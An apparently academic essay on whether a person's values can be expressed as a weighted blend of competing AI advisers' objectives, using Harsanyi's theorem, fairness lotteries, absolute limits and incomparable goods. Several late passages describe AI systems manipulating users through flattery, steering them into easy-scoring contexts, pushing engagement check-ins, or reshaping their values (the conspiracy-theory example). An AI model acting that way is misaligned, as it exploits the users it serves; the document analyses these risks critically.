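| Mountains | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| City | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Coin toss between seaside and mountains | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

One parent wants fair chances, and so scores each option by the smaller of the two assistants' expected utilities. The toss wins with a score of 5. This parent respects unanimity, because if both expected utilities are at least as high under one option, so is the smaller of them. But the seaside and the mountains score only 1 each, so preferring a toss between them breaks independence.

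The other parent wants fair results, and judges each option by how happy the less happy child is once the coin has landed. The toss always leaves one child with 1, so this parent values it at 1 and prefers the city, which scores 4. This parent has an ordinary utility function, with values of 1, 1 and 4 for the three holidays, and therefore satisfies independence. But both assistants prefer the toss, valuing it at 5 and the city at 4, so this parent disagrees with them both.

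Neither parent's values are a blend. Both parents are indifferent between the seaside and the mountains, so a blend would need equal weights. It would then rank the holidays by the sum of the assistants' objectives, which puts the city last. For the parent who wants fair results, the largest loss from following the assistants is 3, so ε is 1.5. A constant value of 2.5 for every holiday would fit just as well, so the assistants' objectives contain no useful information about this parent's values.

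Some preferences for compromise do fit a blend. If the city were worth 7 to both assistants, the same parent's utilities would be 1, 1 and 7, and weights of 1.5 each with a constant of −14 would reproduce them exactly. If it is worth t to both, the only weights that fit are

(t − 1) ÷ (2t − 10)

for each assistant. For a city break worth more than 1, these are positive only if t is above 5. So a blend can favour a compromise that both assistants prefer to the toss, but not one that both would give up for it. The doctor's choice of treatment c, worth 7 to both systems, never depended on a special liking for compromise.

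Competition between AI providers also protects the two parents to different degrees. The first parent has the same protection as a user who guards against the worst weights. For the second parent, the theorem allows a loss of 2ε = 3, which is the full difference between this parent's best and worst holidays.

In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2010) use two coin tosses to separate the two kinds of fairness. In the first, two people both win a prize on heads and neither wins on tails. In the second, one person wins on heads and the other on tails. Each person has an even chance of winning in both tosses, so anyone who looks only at each person's expected utility must be indifferent between them. Many people still prefer the first, in which neither person loses while the other wins. The assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem rule out this preference. In the earlier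 example with Ann, Bob and their fruit, the sum came from assuming that the observer doesn't care whether the two are lucky together or separately.

### Whether independence should govern choices for others

Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that people who act on behalf of others have a duty to follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Sen answered that a higher standard of rationality need not include independence. Hosoya, who reports the exchange, adds that Harsanyi's assumption makes the observer exactly as averse to risk as the individuals are. The assumption therefore rules out the extra caution many people would expect from someone acting for others.

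Harsanyi thought that anyone who objects that a sum allows too much inequality should keep the axioms of rational choice and give up the condition that ties the observer to the individuals' preferences. By this standard, the parent who chooses the city against both assistants' preferences is rational, but the one who tosses a coin is not.

A more recent defence of independence tries to explain away the appeal of the toss. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, suggests that people like it for reasons that the example should leave out:

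- The children may care about the procedure. Losing a public toss may hurt less than being passed over, and the winner may enjoy the place more if the other child had a chance.
- A toss is the obvious way to break a tie, but breaking a tie doesn't require a preference for the toss.
- A toss stops a biased decision-maker from favouring one side, but the example assumes that the decision-maker is impartial.

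To set the first reason aside, Peitler suggests imagining that the toss happens in secret, so that the children learn only who is going.

The explanation about ties is the weakest, because a parent may want the toss even when it risks losing the place. Suppose there is a 2% risk that another family takes the place during the toss, so that tossing gives each child a 49% chance. With weights of 1 each and no constant, the toss scores 0.98 on the blend, which is lower than the score of 1 for sending either child at once. A parent who values equal chances might still accept the 2% risk.

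Fudenberg and Levine give an example with money that doesn't involve a tie. Someone slightly prefers ($8, $5), meaning $8 for themselves and $5 for another person, to ($7, $7). They may still prefer a coin toss between ($1,000, $0) and ($7, $7) to one between ($1,000, $0) and ($8, $5), because the other person already risks getting nothing in the $1,000 outcome. These preferences violate independence, since the tosses differ only in having ($7, $7) or ($8, $5) as the other outcome, and the person prefers ($8, $5) when choosing between those two directly.

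Bias is a good practical reason for a lottery, but it has no bearing on whether a person's values are a blend. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, partly to guard against partiality. A parent who suspects that one assistant argues better than the other might likewise want to flip a coin, because the suspicion is a reason to distrust the advice.

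Peitler also reports that American Arbitration Association arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases. This is weak evidence against tossing coins, because few parties to a legal dispute have exactly equal claims.

The secret toss is a better test, and people's reactions to it differ. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) describes two patients with an equal claim to a single donated kidney. Many people think the outcome is better if the patient who goes without at least had a fair chance. This view doesn't depend on the patient knowing about the draw, so people who hold it should want the toss even when it is secret.

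### Why the parent need not toss again

If tossing a coin is better than sending the first child, the parent seems to have the same reason to toss again after the first child wins, and again after every later toss. The economist Mark Machina answered this in 1989 with the example of a mother who refuses a second toss because the losing child has already had a chance.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson trace the objection to an assumption called consequentialism, which says that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. A parent who follows this rule ignores the first toss and faces the original problem again. A parent who values equal chances has no reason to follow the rule and can stop after the first toss, which already provided those chances. The colleague who tossed a coin between treatments had no such reason to stop, because nobody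 was owed a chance.

Epstein and Segal use an example to show what remembering the toss involves. Two people compete for one unit of health, which is worth 10 to whoever gets it. They also divide two units of money, and each person values one unit at 2 and both at 3. Society multiplies the two people's expected utilities and prefers the option with the higher product. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7.

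Suppose the first person wins the toss. Carrying out the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so society would now want to break its promise. To avoid this, it has to count what would have happened on the other side of the coin, where the utilities would have been 2 and 12. Averaging both sides before multiplying gives

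¼ × (2 + u₁) × (12 + u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that the two people get now. The original plan scores 49, and giving all the money to the loser scores only 45. Society keeps its promise by giving more weight to the winner's remaining interests, because the loser would have done well if the coin had landed the other way. An AI tool that stored only the family's current options couldn't make this adjustment, and would reopen the decision after every draw.

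Harsanyi also asked why an artificial lottery should be fairer than the natural lottery of birth and life history, which has already taken place. Epstein and Segal agree with him in some cases. If organ transplants were free of risk and cost, society could randomly select someone to swap organs with each person whose organ failed. This policy would leave the sum of utilities unchanged, since it only changes who is ill. Their theory can reject it, because the natural lottery has already decided who is ill and people no longer have equal claims to healthy organs.

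The reply leaves open when the counting starts. If one child missed last year's course because of illness, the parent has to decide whether that was a lottery the child lost or whether both children begin again as equals. Epstein and Segal say that their model doesn't settle such questions.

### Counting fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed keeping independence and describing the outcomes more fully. If a fair procedure matters, "the first child goes after a fair toss" and "the first child goes because the parent chose" are different outcomes, and the parent can value them differently without violating any axiom.

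Suppose the parent gives a value of 1 to sending either child without a toss and 1.2 to sending either child after a toss. These values form a utility function that favours the toss. Whether it is a blend depends on the assistants' objectives.

| Outcome | Parent | First assistant, place only | Second assistant, place only | First assistant, place and procedure | Second assistant, place and procedure |
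|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First child, chosen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second child, chosen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First child, after a toss | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second child, after a toss | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the assistants' utilities depend only on who gets the place, they are indifferent between a fair toss and an even chance of either arbitrary choice. The parent is not indifferent, so the unanimity condition fails and ε is 0.1. If each assistant also assigns a value of 0.2 to its child losing a fair toss, the assistants' utilities add up exactly to the parent's.

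Redescription therefore resolves the conflict with independence but shifts the problem to the AI systems' objectives, because a blend can express the parent's concern for fairness only if at least one of those objectives includes it. Adding a third system that rated only procedures, with a weight of 0.2, would also work. But a company that builds assistants to win places for their owners may have no reason to include fair procedures in their objectives.

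Redescription also makes some of the required lotteries hard to understand. The axioms cover every lottery over the four outcomes, including one that is certain to yield "the first child, after a toss", even though a fair toss can't have a certain winner. Bradley and Stefánsson ask more generally whether any redescription can accommodate the preference for the toss without contradiction.

They suggest that a chance can have value in itself. If the place is worth 1 to each child and an even chance of it is worth 0.6, the toss gives the children a total of 1.2 and sending one child gives a total of 1, so adding up the children's values can favour the toss. But an assistant that values an even chance at 0.6 breaks the expected-utility axioms itself, unless the description of each outcome includes the chances that led to it.

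### A formula that rewards equal chances

Epstein and Segal replace independence with two weaker conditions. The first says that if two options are equally good, a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of the other is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other split. The second says that if two options are equally good overall but people disagree about which is better, a fair toss between them is better than either. They also assume continuity, and that an option is better if it helps someone and harms nobody. They prove that the person then ranks options by a quadratic function of everyone's expected utilities, which can include squares and products as well as simple multiples.

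One version for two assistants with expected utilities u₁ and u₂ is

W = λ × (u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 the formula becomes (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options just as the sum does. Lower values of λ penalize differences between the two expected utilities more heavily.

| Option | W with λ = 0 | W with λ = ½ | W with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 18 | 59 | 100 |
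| Mountains | 18 | 59 | 100 |
| City | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| Coin toss between seaside and mountains | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The toss ranks first whenever λ is below 1. The city ranks above the seaside only if λ is below 0.28. The formula always counts a gain to the better-off child as an improvement, unlike a rule based only on the smaller expected utility.

However, the formula needs more information than a blend does. Adding 10 to all the first assistant's utilities doesn't change its preferences, but with λ = 0 the scores for seaside, mountains, city and toss become 38, 198, 112 and 150, so the mountains now score highest. In a blend, the added 10 would only change the constant. Someone who uses this version of W has to know how well off each child is compared with the other, as well as how much each would gain.

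### The case for looking only at results

The economist Marc Fleurbaey defends the opposite departure from a blend, in which the final results matter and the systems' shared preference for a gamble doesn't settle the choice. Greaves cites such an argument by Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, who advise people to decide as they would with full information.

In the holiday example, both children prefer the coin toss to the city only because neither knows who will lose. The parent doesn't know either, but does know that one child will end up with 9 and the other with 1. If the parent would choose the city over both the seaside and the mountains, learning how the coin will land could not change that choice, so the parent can choose the city without waiting to find out.

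This is a good argument when losing is very bad for someone and a tolerable compromise exists. The children could answer that they understood the risk and both wanted to take it. Much depends on whether people may gamble with their own prospects when someone else has to decide.

The argument does not support Diamond's toss, because exactly one child goes on the course whether or not the parent tosses a coin. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the toss cannot rank higher under any theory that values each final result without regard to its chance before combining those values. Someone can care about both fair chances and fair results, and Fudenberg and Levine describe preferences of this kind. Such preferences violate both independence and the unanimity condition, so they are further from a weighted blend than either parent's.

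### Who has a claim to a fair chance

Tossing a coin between treatments a and b would give each drug company an equal chance of a sale, but that is no reason for the doctor to do it. The companies' systems have objectives, but the doctor does not owe it to the systems to meet those objectives.

Broome's theory of fairness explains the difference. *Treating Broome Fairly* summarizes the theory as the equal treatment of equal claims. On this view, an outcome can be perfectly fair even if no candidate gets anything, so a parent who sent neither child would be treating them fairly. The parent needs some other reason to use the place, such as the good it does. So Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, can ask when fairness requires a random choice without assuming that only fairness counts.

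If two patients equally need the only dose of treatment c and each has an AI system acting for them, the doctor is in the parent's position and Diamond's objection applies in full. But two commercial rivals could have the same utility functions as these systems, so the mathematics can't show whether a system represents someone with a claim. The person using the blend has to decide that separately.

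Claims can also be unequal. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) discusses Broome's proposal that each person's chance should match the strength of their claim. If one patient's claim is twice as strong as the other's, their chances would be two thirds and one third. But a blend with weights of ⅔ and ⅓ would rank giving the dose to the first patient for certain above any lottery, and so would a blend with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Only equal weights allow a lottery, and they rank all odds equally.

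A tool can use a lottery even if its objective doesn't favor one. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) proposes a weighted utilitarian rule that chooses at random, and presents this as an answer to Diamond. A family could agree that its AI tool will toss a coin whenever its scores for the children are close. The fairness would come from the rule for using the blend, since the blend would still give the coin toss no extra value.

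The problem also shrinks when there is more to share. Suppose the course has two places, and each child values one place at 1 and a second at a further 0.6. Giving each child one place produces a total of 2, while giving both to one child produces 1.6. An equal-weight blend therefore gives each child a place, even though it includes no concern for fairness. The objection matters most for single decisions that nobody can balance out later, like the one about the kidney.

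### Experiments on fair chances

People often treat a fair chance as a substitute for a fair share. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2006), in *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries*, studied a bargaining game in which one player made a proposal and the other accepted or rejected it. The pattern of acceptances and rejections was similar whether the possible proposals included an equal division or, in its place, an unbiased lottery. In a second game, where a random draw selected the offer, players accepted an unequal offer more readily if the draw was unbiased than if it favoured that offer. Existing models of fairness, which dealt mainly with final payoffs, could not explain these results.

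Krawczyk and Le Lec, in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, let participants share their chances of winning a prize with a passive second player. They varied how much participants had to give up to share. Each participant made decisions under both a competitive lottery, in which one player's win was the other's loss, and a lottery in which the two players had independent draws.

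The competitive lottery isolates the concern for fair chances. If a player keeps a 70% chance of winning and gives away 30%, there is still exactly one winner, so sharing can't make the results more equal. With independent draws at the same odds, both players win 21% of the time and neither wins 21% of the time, so results are equal in 42% of cases. A substantial fraction of participants shared even in the competitive lottery, although they shared less than with independent draws. This suggests that people care about both chances and results.

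Researchers later disputed whether a concern for chances was enough to explain such behaviour. Brock, Lange and Ozbay compared ordinary dictator games, in which one person divides money with another, with versions in which one or both payoffs depended on chance. The expected payoffs were the same in every version. In 2013 they concluded that neither fair chances nor fair results could fully account for what people gave.

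Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) objected in *Dictating the Risk* that the most relevant versions did not differ significantly. They also pointed out that the conclusion assumed participants were neutral towards risk. Someone who thinks a gamble is worth less to the other person than its average payoff may give a different amount for that reason alone. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2016) replied in *Dictating the Risk*, restating their view that a model with both concerns may describe the behaviour best.

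None of these experiments measured how much utility people would give up for a fair chance, which we would need to know to judge how far their values are from a blend. In several, the person deciding also had money at stake, unlike Diamond's impartial government. Giving away part of one's own chance shows generosity as well as a concern for equality.

Someone's preferences may also change after the coin lands. Suppose a parent chooses the toss between the seaside and the mountains because it gives both children a fair chance. When the seaside wins, the parent feels sorry for the second child and books the city break instead.

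If an AI tool learned this parent's values from their choices, its conclusions would depend on whether it asked before or after the draw.

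## Other values that do not fit: neglected concerns, absolute limits, incomparable goods

A person may care about something that no AI system's objective includes. Suppose a patient agrees with the doctor about treatments a, b and c, and can buy them from two pharmacies, one of which sells its customers' records to advertisers. The patient values privacy, and assigns 9 to buying c from the pharmacy that keeps records private and 7 to buying it from the other. The two original systems' utilities depend only on the treatment, so every weighted blend gives both purchases the same number. The closest a blend can get is 8 for both, which is one point off. Whenever every system gives two outcomes the same utility, the alignment error ε is at least half of the person's utility gap between them, whatever the weights are.

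This patient has an ordinary utility function but violates the unanimity condition because they prefer one option to another when both systems are indifferent. When ε is 1, the guarantee for users of competing systems allows a loss of two points, which is the full value of privacy.

Competition can give the patient more than the guarantee does. Suppose again that the treatments come in unmarked boxes, and that the patient doesn't know which pharmacy sells records. If both systems recommend c and never mention the pharmacies, the patient gets 7 + 1 = 8 on average. The first system could win the patient by naming the private pharmacy and recommending a in a quarter of cases. This would give the patient 8.5 and raise the system's own expected utility from 7 to 7.5. The second system could then make the patient a better offer, and the competition can stop only when the patient always gets c from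 the private pharmacy.

That works because the providers have something else to compete for. If c were the only treatment, no provider would gain by naming the private pharmacy, so silence could be an equilibrium. A defender of blends would then look for another system to add, such as a privacy group's system with a utility of 1 for the private pharmacy and 0 for the other. A weight of 2 on that system would make the blend exact.

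### Interests that all the systems share

Companies may also share an interest that conflicts with the user's. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that when recommender systems learn by trial and error, their reward is generally engagement, such as clicks. Suppose each treatment comes in a basic plan and a plan with daily check-ins on a chatbot app, and both AI companies earn money from the app. The check-ins raise each system's utility by one point and lower the patient's by one point.

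| Plan | Patient | First AI system | Second AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, basic | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| a, with check-ins | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| b, basic | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| b, with check-ins | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| c, basic | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| c, with check-ins | 6 | 8 | 8 |

To match the patient's preference between the two plans for c, the weights would have to add up to −1, so at least one would be negative. But the basic plans alone require weights of ½ and ½, so not even a linear sum fits all six plans. The smallest possible ε is 1, because both systems value two options equally that the patient values differently. One option is the basic plan for c. The other is a gamble with an even chance of c with check-ins or a coin toss between a and b with check-ins. Both systems value each option at 7, while the patient values the basic plan at 7 and the gamble at 5.

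Competition may not help in this case. Suppose the patient can't tell the six plans apart without advice, and both systems always recommend c with check-ins, which is worth 6 to the patient. In every row, the patient's number and the first system's add up to 14 or less, so any offer worth at least 6 to the patient is worth at most 8 to the first system, and it already gets 8. The same is true of the second system, so neither gains by dropping the check-ins.

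A patient who can recognize the check-ins and decline them doesn't need this protection. Otherwise, the market needs a provider with the opposite interest, such as a company that charges a flat fee and pays for each check-in itself. The blend becomes exact if we add a system, with a weight of 2, whose utility is 1 for any basic plan and 0 for any other plan.

### Different weights for different subjects

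Someone may trust one system's priorities on health and another's on money. Suppose the first system always favours the more expensive option and the second always favours the cheaper one. The person wants an expensive, thorough medical test and a cheap investment fund. The person and both systems each give one point for every choice that matches their preference.

| Medical test | Fund | Person | First AI system | Second AI system |
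|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Cheap | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expensive | Expensive | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheap | Cheap | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cheap | Expensive | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both systems are indifferent between the top and bottom rows, which are the person's best and worst outcomes. So ε is 1, and a constant would fit the person's values as well as the best weighted blend does. Again, the person satisfies the expected-utility axioms but not the unanimity condition.

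A separate blend for each subject fits exactly, with weights of 1 and 0 for medical tests and 0 and 1 for funds. These blends can help the person under competition if they choose a provider separately for each subject, because we can then treat their medical and financial decisions as those of two different users. The weak market alignment condition of Collina and colleagues then holds exactly, so providers that can tailor their policies to each subject have to give good advice on both. A person who must choose one provider for everything doesn't get this guarantee.

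Even some critics of utility functions accept them for narrow tasks. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the "preferentist" approach, which treats human values as preferences for AI systems to satisfy. But they agree that people usually know how to trade off quality against cost when buying groceries, or time against comfort when planning a trip. For AI systems with a limited scope, they consider it reasonable to measure each value separately and change the weights with the context.

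Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that if a single system handles all these contexts and maximizes its total score, it has an incentive to steer the user towards contexts where high scores are easy to get. For example, if it usually scores 8 on health questions and 5 on money questions, it gains three points by persuading the user to treat a question about dental insurance as a health question. They suggest building systems that have no preference between different sequences of contexts, but say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

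Using a separate blend for each subject also requires that the subjects don't interact. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) calls a priority inseparable if it favours one option in some circumstances and the alternative in others. For example, someone who wants to avoid two large bills in one year might choose the expensive medical test only if they also choose the cheap fund. No fixed set of weights for medical tests alone can express this preference. A utility function over complete outcomes can, so a single blend may still fit if the systems' objectives include the interaction.

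### Absolute limits

Some people say they would never accept any risk of a particular harm. Suppose a patient with headaches would not accept any chance of going blind in return for relief. The first AI system's objective depends only on the patient's sight, and the second's depends only on relief. The patient ranks options by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties.

This patient meets the unanimity condition, because an option that is at least as good for both sight and relief is always at least as good for the patient. The patient's preferences violate the continuity axiom. The patient ranks keeping sight without relief between keeping sight with relief and going blind, but no lottery over those two outcomes is exactly as good. Any chance of blindness makes the lottery worse, and without that chance it is sight with relief, which is better.

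A blend can approximate the limit with a very large weight. Suppose sight has a weight of 1,000,000 and full relief adds 1 point. A blindness risk of p then subtracts 1,000,000p points, so taking the risk for full relief raises the blended score whenever p is below one in a million. For a tenth of the relief, the threshold is one in ten million. Raising the weight lowers these thresholds but never to zero.

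A large weight can stand in for an absolute limit if very small differences in risk don't occur. If the available treatments' risks are either equal or differ by at least 1 in 100,000, a weight of a million leads to the same choices as the limit. Limits on one's own actions are even easier to replace with a weight. Someone who refuses to sign a false statement knows whether they are signing one, so the weight only has to exceed the value of everything they could gain by signing.

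Blends can also express some cases where no amount of one good makes up for losing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the philosopher James Griffin's idea that one value can "trump" another, meaning that any amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. If the utility of money levels off below the utility of sight, no sum of money makes up for the certainty of going blind. But a person with this utility function would still accept a small enough risk of blindness in exchange for money.

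The best defence of blends is that few people have absolute limits on risk. Travelling to the clinic carries some risk of a blinding injury, and so does staying at home. A person with a true limit would have to choose whichever risk was smaller, even if the difference were one in a trillion, and relief would almost never affect the decision. People who cross a street for $10 behave more as if they put a very large but finite weight on avoiding serious injury.

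Harsanyi's theorem can also be extended to people who do have such limits. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version in which a utility can be a list of numbers instead of a single number. We can compare two lists by their first numbers, using the second numbers only to break ties. The headache patient's list has the first system's utility for sight followed by the second system's utility for relief. Competition still protects this patient in the selection game, because the exact proof assumes only that the patient ranks all the options and accepts whatever every system weakly prefers.

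The protection is much weaker if the fit is only approximate. If sight has a million times the weight of relief, then on a scale from 0 to 1, sight takes up almost the whole scale and relief about a millionth of it. An ε of 0.01 would usually count as a good fit, but it allows a loss of 0.02, which could be a 2% chance of blindness. Keeping the added risk below one in a million would require an ε below one in two million. Even then, relief would have no meaningful protection, because losing it entirely would lower the score by only about a millionth.

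### Goods that a person cannot compare

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. If it is correct, the person's preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them.

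Suppose one AI system cares about financial security and rates law at 8 and music at 4, while another cares about artistic fulfilment and rates them at 3 and 7. A person whose preferences correspond to a set of weights, from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first system, can't rank the two careers:

| Option | Value with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Value with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 | 6 |
| Law with a small raise | 5.08 | 6.12 |
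| Music | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The raise adds 0.2 to the first system's rating of law, which makes law better under every admissible weight but not enough to rank it above music. A raise that added more than 2 points would put law above music. In an example from McCarthy and colleagues, no raise would be enough. Their imaginary person can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love and finds money infinitely less valuable than either, so money only breaks ties.

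Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "at least as good as" is vague, like "bald". On this view, the claim that law is better may be neither true nor false. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but the principle behind this argument faces many counterexamples.

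Chang argues that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To show that very different things can still be comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. If one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Michelangelo must also be comparable with Mozart. Elson objects in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with", like the puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time.

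What an AI tool should do depends on which explanation is right. If the person is merely ignorant, one set of weights is correct, and a few months in a law office might help identify it. If the careers are on a par, or the comparison is vague, there may be no fact that makes 0.47 a better weight than 0.53. Small-improvement cases alone can't settle the dispute, because the person would hesitate in the same way under all three explanations.

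Some defenders of completeness argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because they can leave a person worse off. A lawyer who has received a raise might swap that job for a career in music, and later swap music for the old job without the raise. Neither swap goes against the lawyer's preferences, but together they leave the lawyer in the same job with lower pay. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reply that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

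A better defence of blends is that any weights in the admissible range are consistent with every preference the person actually has. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would never rank the old legal job above the one with the raise. But they would rank law above music, by 5.75 to 5.35, while weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would rank music above law, so whoever chose the weights would be choosing the person's career. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that such arbitrary weights suppress real conflicts between values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should admit that the choice is hard, provide information and leave the decision to the person.

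To do that, the assistant has to notice that a choice is hard, and the usual training data make this difficult. Researchers make people pick one of two options and assume that they choose somewhat randomly, like the user in the market model, but pick an option more often the higher its utility is. Suppose the person picks law over music half the time, with or without the raise. Under the researchers' assumption, this implies that the raise is worth nothing. But the person always picks the legal job with the raise over the one without it, which implies that the raise is worth something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that forced choices can make a fully rational person look irrational in this way, and recommends letting people say that they can't compare the options.

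Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that even AI agents built to optimize several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes Chang's proposal to design AI systems that recognize when options are on a par, as two differently qualified job candidates may be.

Sometimes a person can avoid choosing weights by finding a new option. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers someone who is committed to both compassion and honesty but doesn't know how to weigh them. Thinking about an action in more detail may reveal a version that is better by both standards, such as a kind way to tell the truth. In the career example, a legal job at an orchestra with time to perform might rate 8 for security and 7 for fulfilment, which would place it above law and music as first described under every set of weights.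 Searching for such an option is worthwhile unless the person is already certain that none exists.

### Caution about risk

No blend can match the choices in Allais's example, because they violate independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such choices can nevertheless be rational. On Buchak's theory, people may care about how an option's possible results are spread out, as well as about their average. To value a lottery with two possible outcomes, take the utility of the worse one and add the possible gain, multiplied by a function r of its probability:

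value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

If r(p) = p, this is the expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is lower than p. With more than two outcomes, the person adds each further increase in utility, multiplied by r of the probability of an outcome at least that good.

For example, suppose r(p) = p^1.2 and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The certain $2,400 is then worth 2,400 and Allais's first gamble about 2,398, so the person takes the certain sum. In the second pair, the 34% chance of $2,400 is worth about 658 and the 33% chance of $2,500 about 661, so the person takes the chance at $2,500.

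A blend can still approximate the person's values. With this r, a lottery's value falls short of its expected utility by at most 6.7% of the person's utility range. Suppose the person's utilities for outcomes are an exact blend of the systems' utilities, and every system weakly prefers L to M. Then L's expected utility for the person is at least as high as M's, so accepting L instead of M lowers the value they get by at most 6.7% of the range. The guarantee in the selection game weakens by the same amount, as long as the person can commit in advance to how they will act on the advice. For a more cautious person with r(p) = p², the limit is 25%.

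The problem also shrinks when someone judges many small decisions together. With r(p) = p², a coin toss between 0 and 1 is worth only 0.25, but the average of 100 independent tosses is worth about 0.47. So a blend may serve this person well for small, frequent decisions but badly for a single risky operation.

Another possible reply treats the caution as part of the outcomes. Getting nothing may feel worse after giving up a certain $2,400 than after taking a long shot, so we could count the two cases as different outcomes. As with fair procedures, a blend can express this difference only if the systems' objectives include it.

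### How the person reaches a decision

In Collina and colleagues' model, utility depends only on the user's action and the state of the world. If two conversations lead the doctor to prescribe c for the same patient, they have the same utility, even if one presented the evidence and the other relied on flattery and false urgency. A doctor who cares about the difference may satisfy all four axioms and still have values that no utility function over actions and states can express. The same is true of someone who wants to make their own decisions and would rather hear both sides than receive a recommendation.

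Harsanyi's theorem allows us to count the conversation as part of the outcome, but the AI systems' objectives may then omit the doctor's concern, or conflict with it if flattery increases drug sales. The proof for the selection game also requires the aligned policy to lead to the same lottery whichever provider adopts it. That requirement fails if someone cares which company influences them, because the provider's identity is then part of the outcome.

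A more promising reply is to leave these values out of the sum and treat them as rules for the providers. Suppose a law forbids certain methods of persuasion. If every provider can adopt the best policy the law permits, the proof still holds, and the user does nearly as well as with an aligned system that follows the same law. This is close to the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on.

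Someone has to enforce such rules. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (Lang, 2025) responds to the worry that powerful actors could use personal AI advisers to manipulate people. It argues that the proposed design should prevent outsiders from interfering, provided that developers honour it. The market theorem doesn't show that developers would do so, because its assumptions about users rule out deception.

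### Values that change through use

Harsanyi's theorem applies to one fixed set of preferences. Suppose the doctor, who rated a, b and c at 5, 5 and 7, spends a year using the first system and comes to rate them at 8, 2 and 7. The doctor now prefers a, the drug the first system favours. Both sets of ratings are exact blends of the two systems' utilities, so the doctor passes the unanimity test before and after the change. The test therefore can't detect that the first company has gained a customer by changing what the customer values.

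A small change in a person's values weakens the guarantee only to a limited extent. If no outcome's utility changes by more than d, a blend that was within ε of the old values is within ε + d of the new ones, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2(ε + d), measured by the new values. For this doctor d is 3, and the allowed loss of 6 covers the whole range from 2 to 8, so the guarantee does not rule out even the worst outcome.

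Carroll and colleagues show how an AI system can gain by changing its user's values. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first exposure counts as −100 by Bob's original values but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure counts as +100 by his new values. If there are more than two rounds, a system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore keep showing him conspiracy theories.

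Judging everything by the user's original values can also go wrong. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, the system would work to keep him one. A therapy chatbot might likewise reinforce unhealthy thinking that its user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI system whose user's preferences can change. Each objective either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing. The mathematics can't separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence seems welcome. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

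One response is to aim for the preferences the person would have with better information. If the doctor's ratings changed because new trials showed that a works well, the new ratings are the better guide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for changes that come from learning or reflection. But they point out that it doesn't help when people's values drift, when people adapt to bad circumstances, or when they deliberately take up a new way of life, because their new preferences are then no better informed than their old ones.

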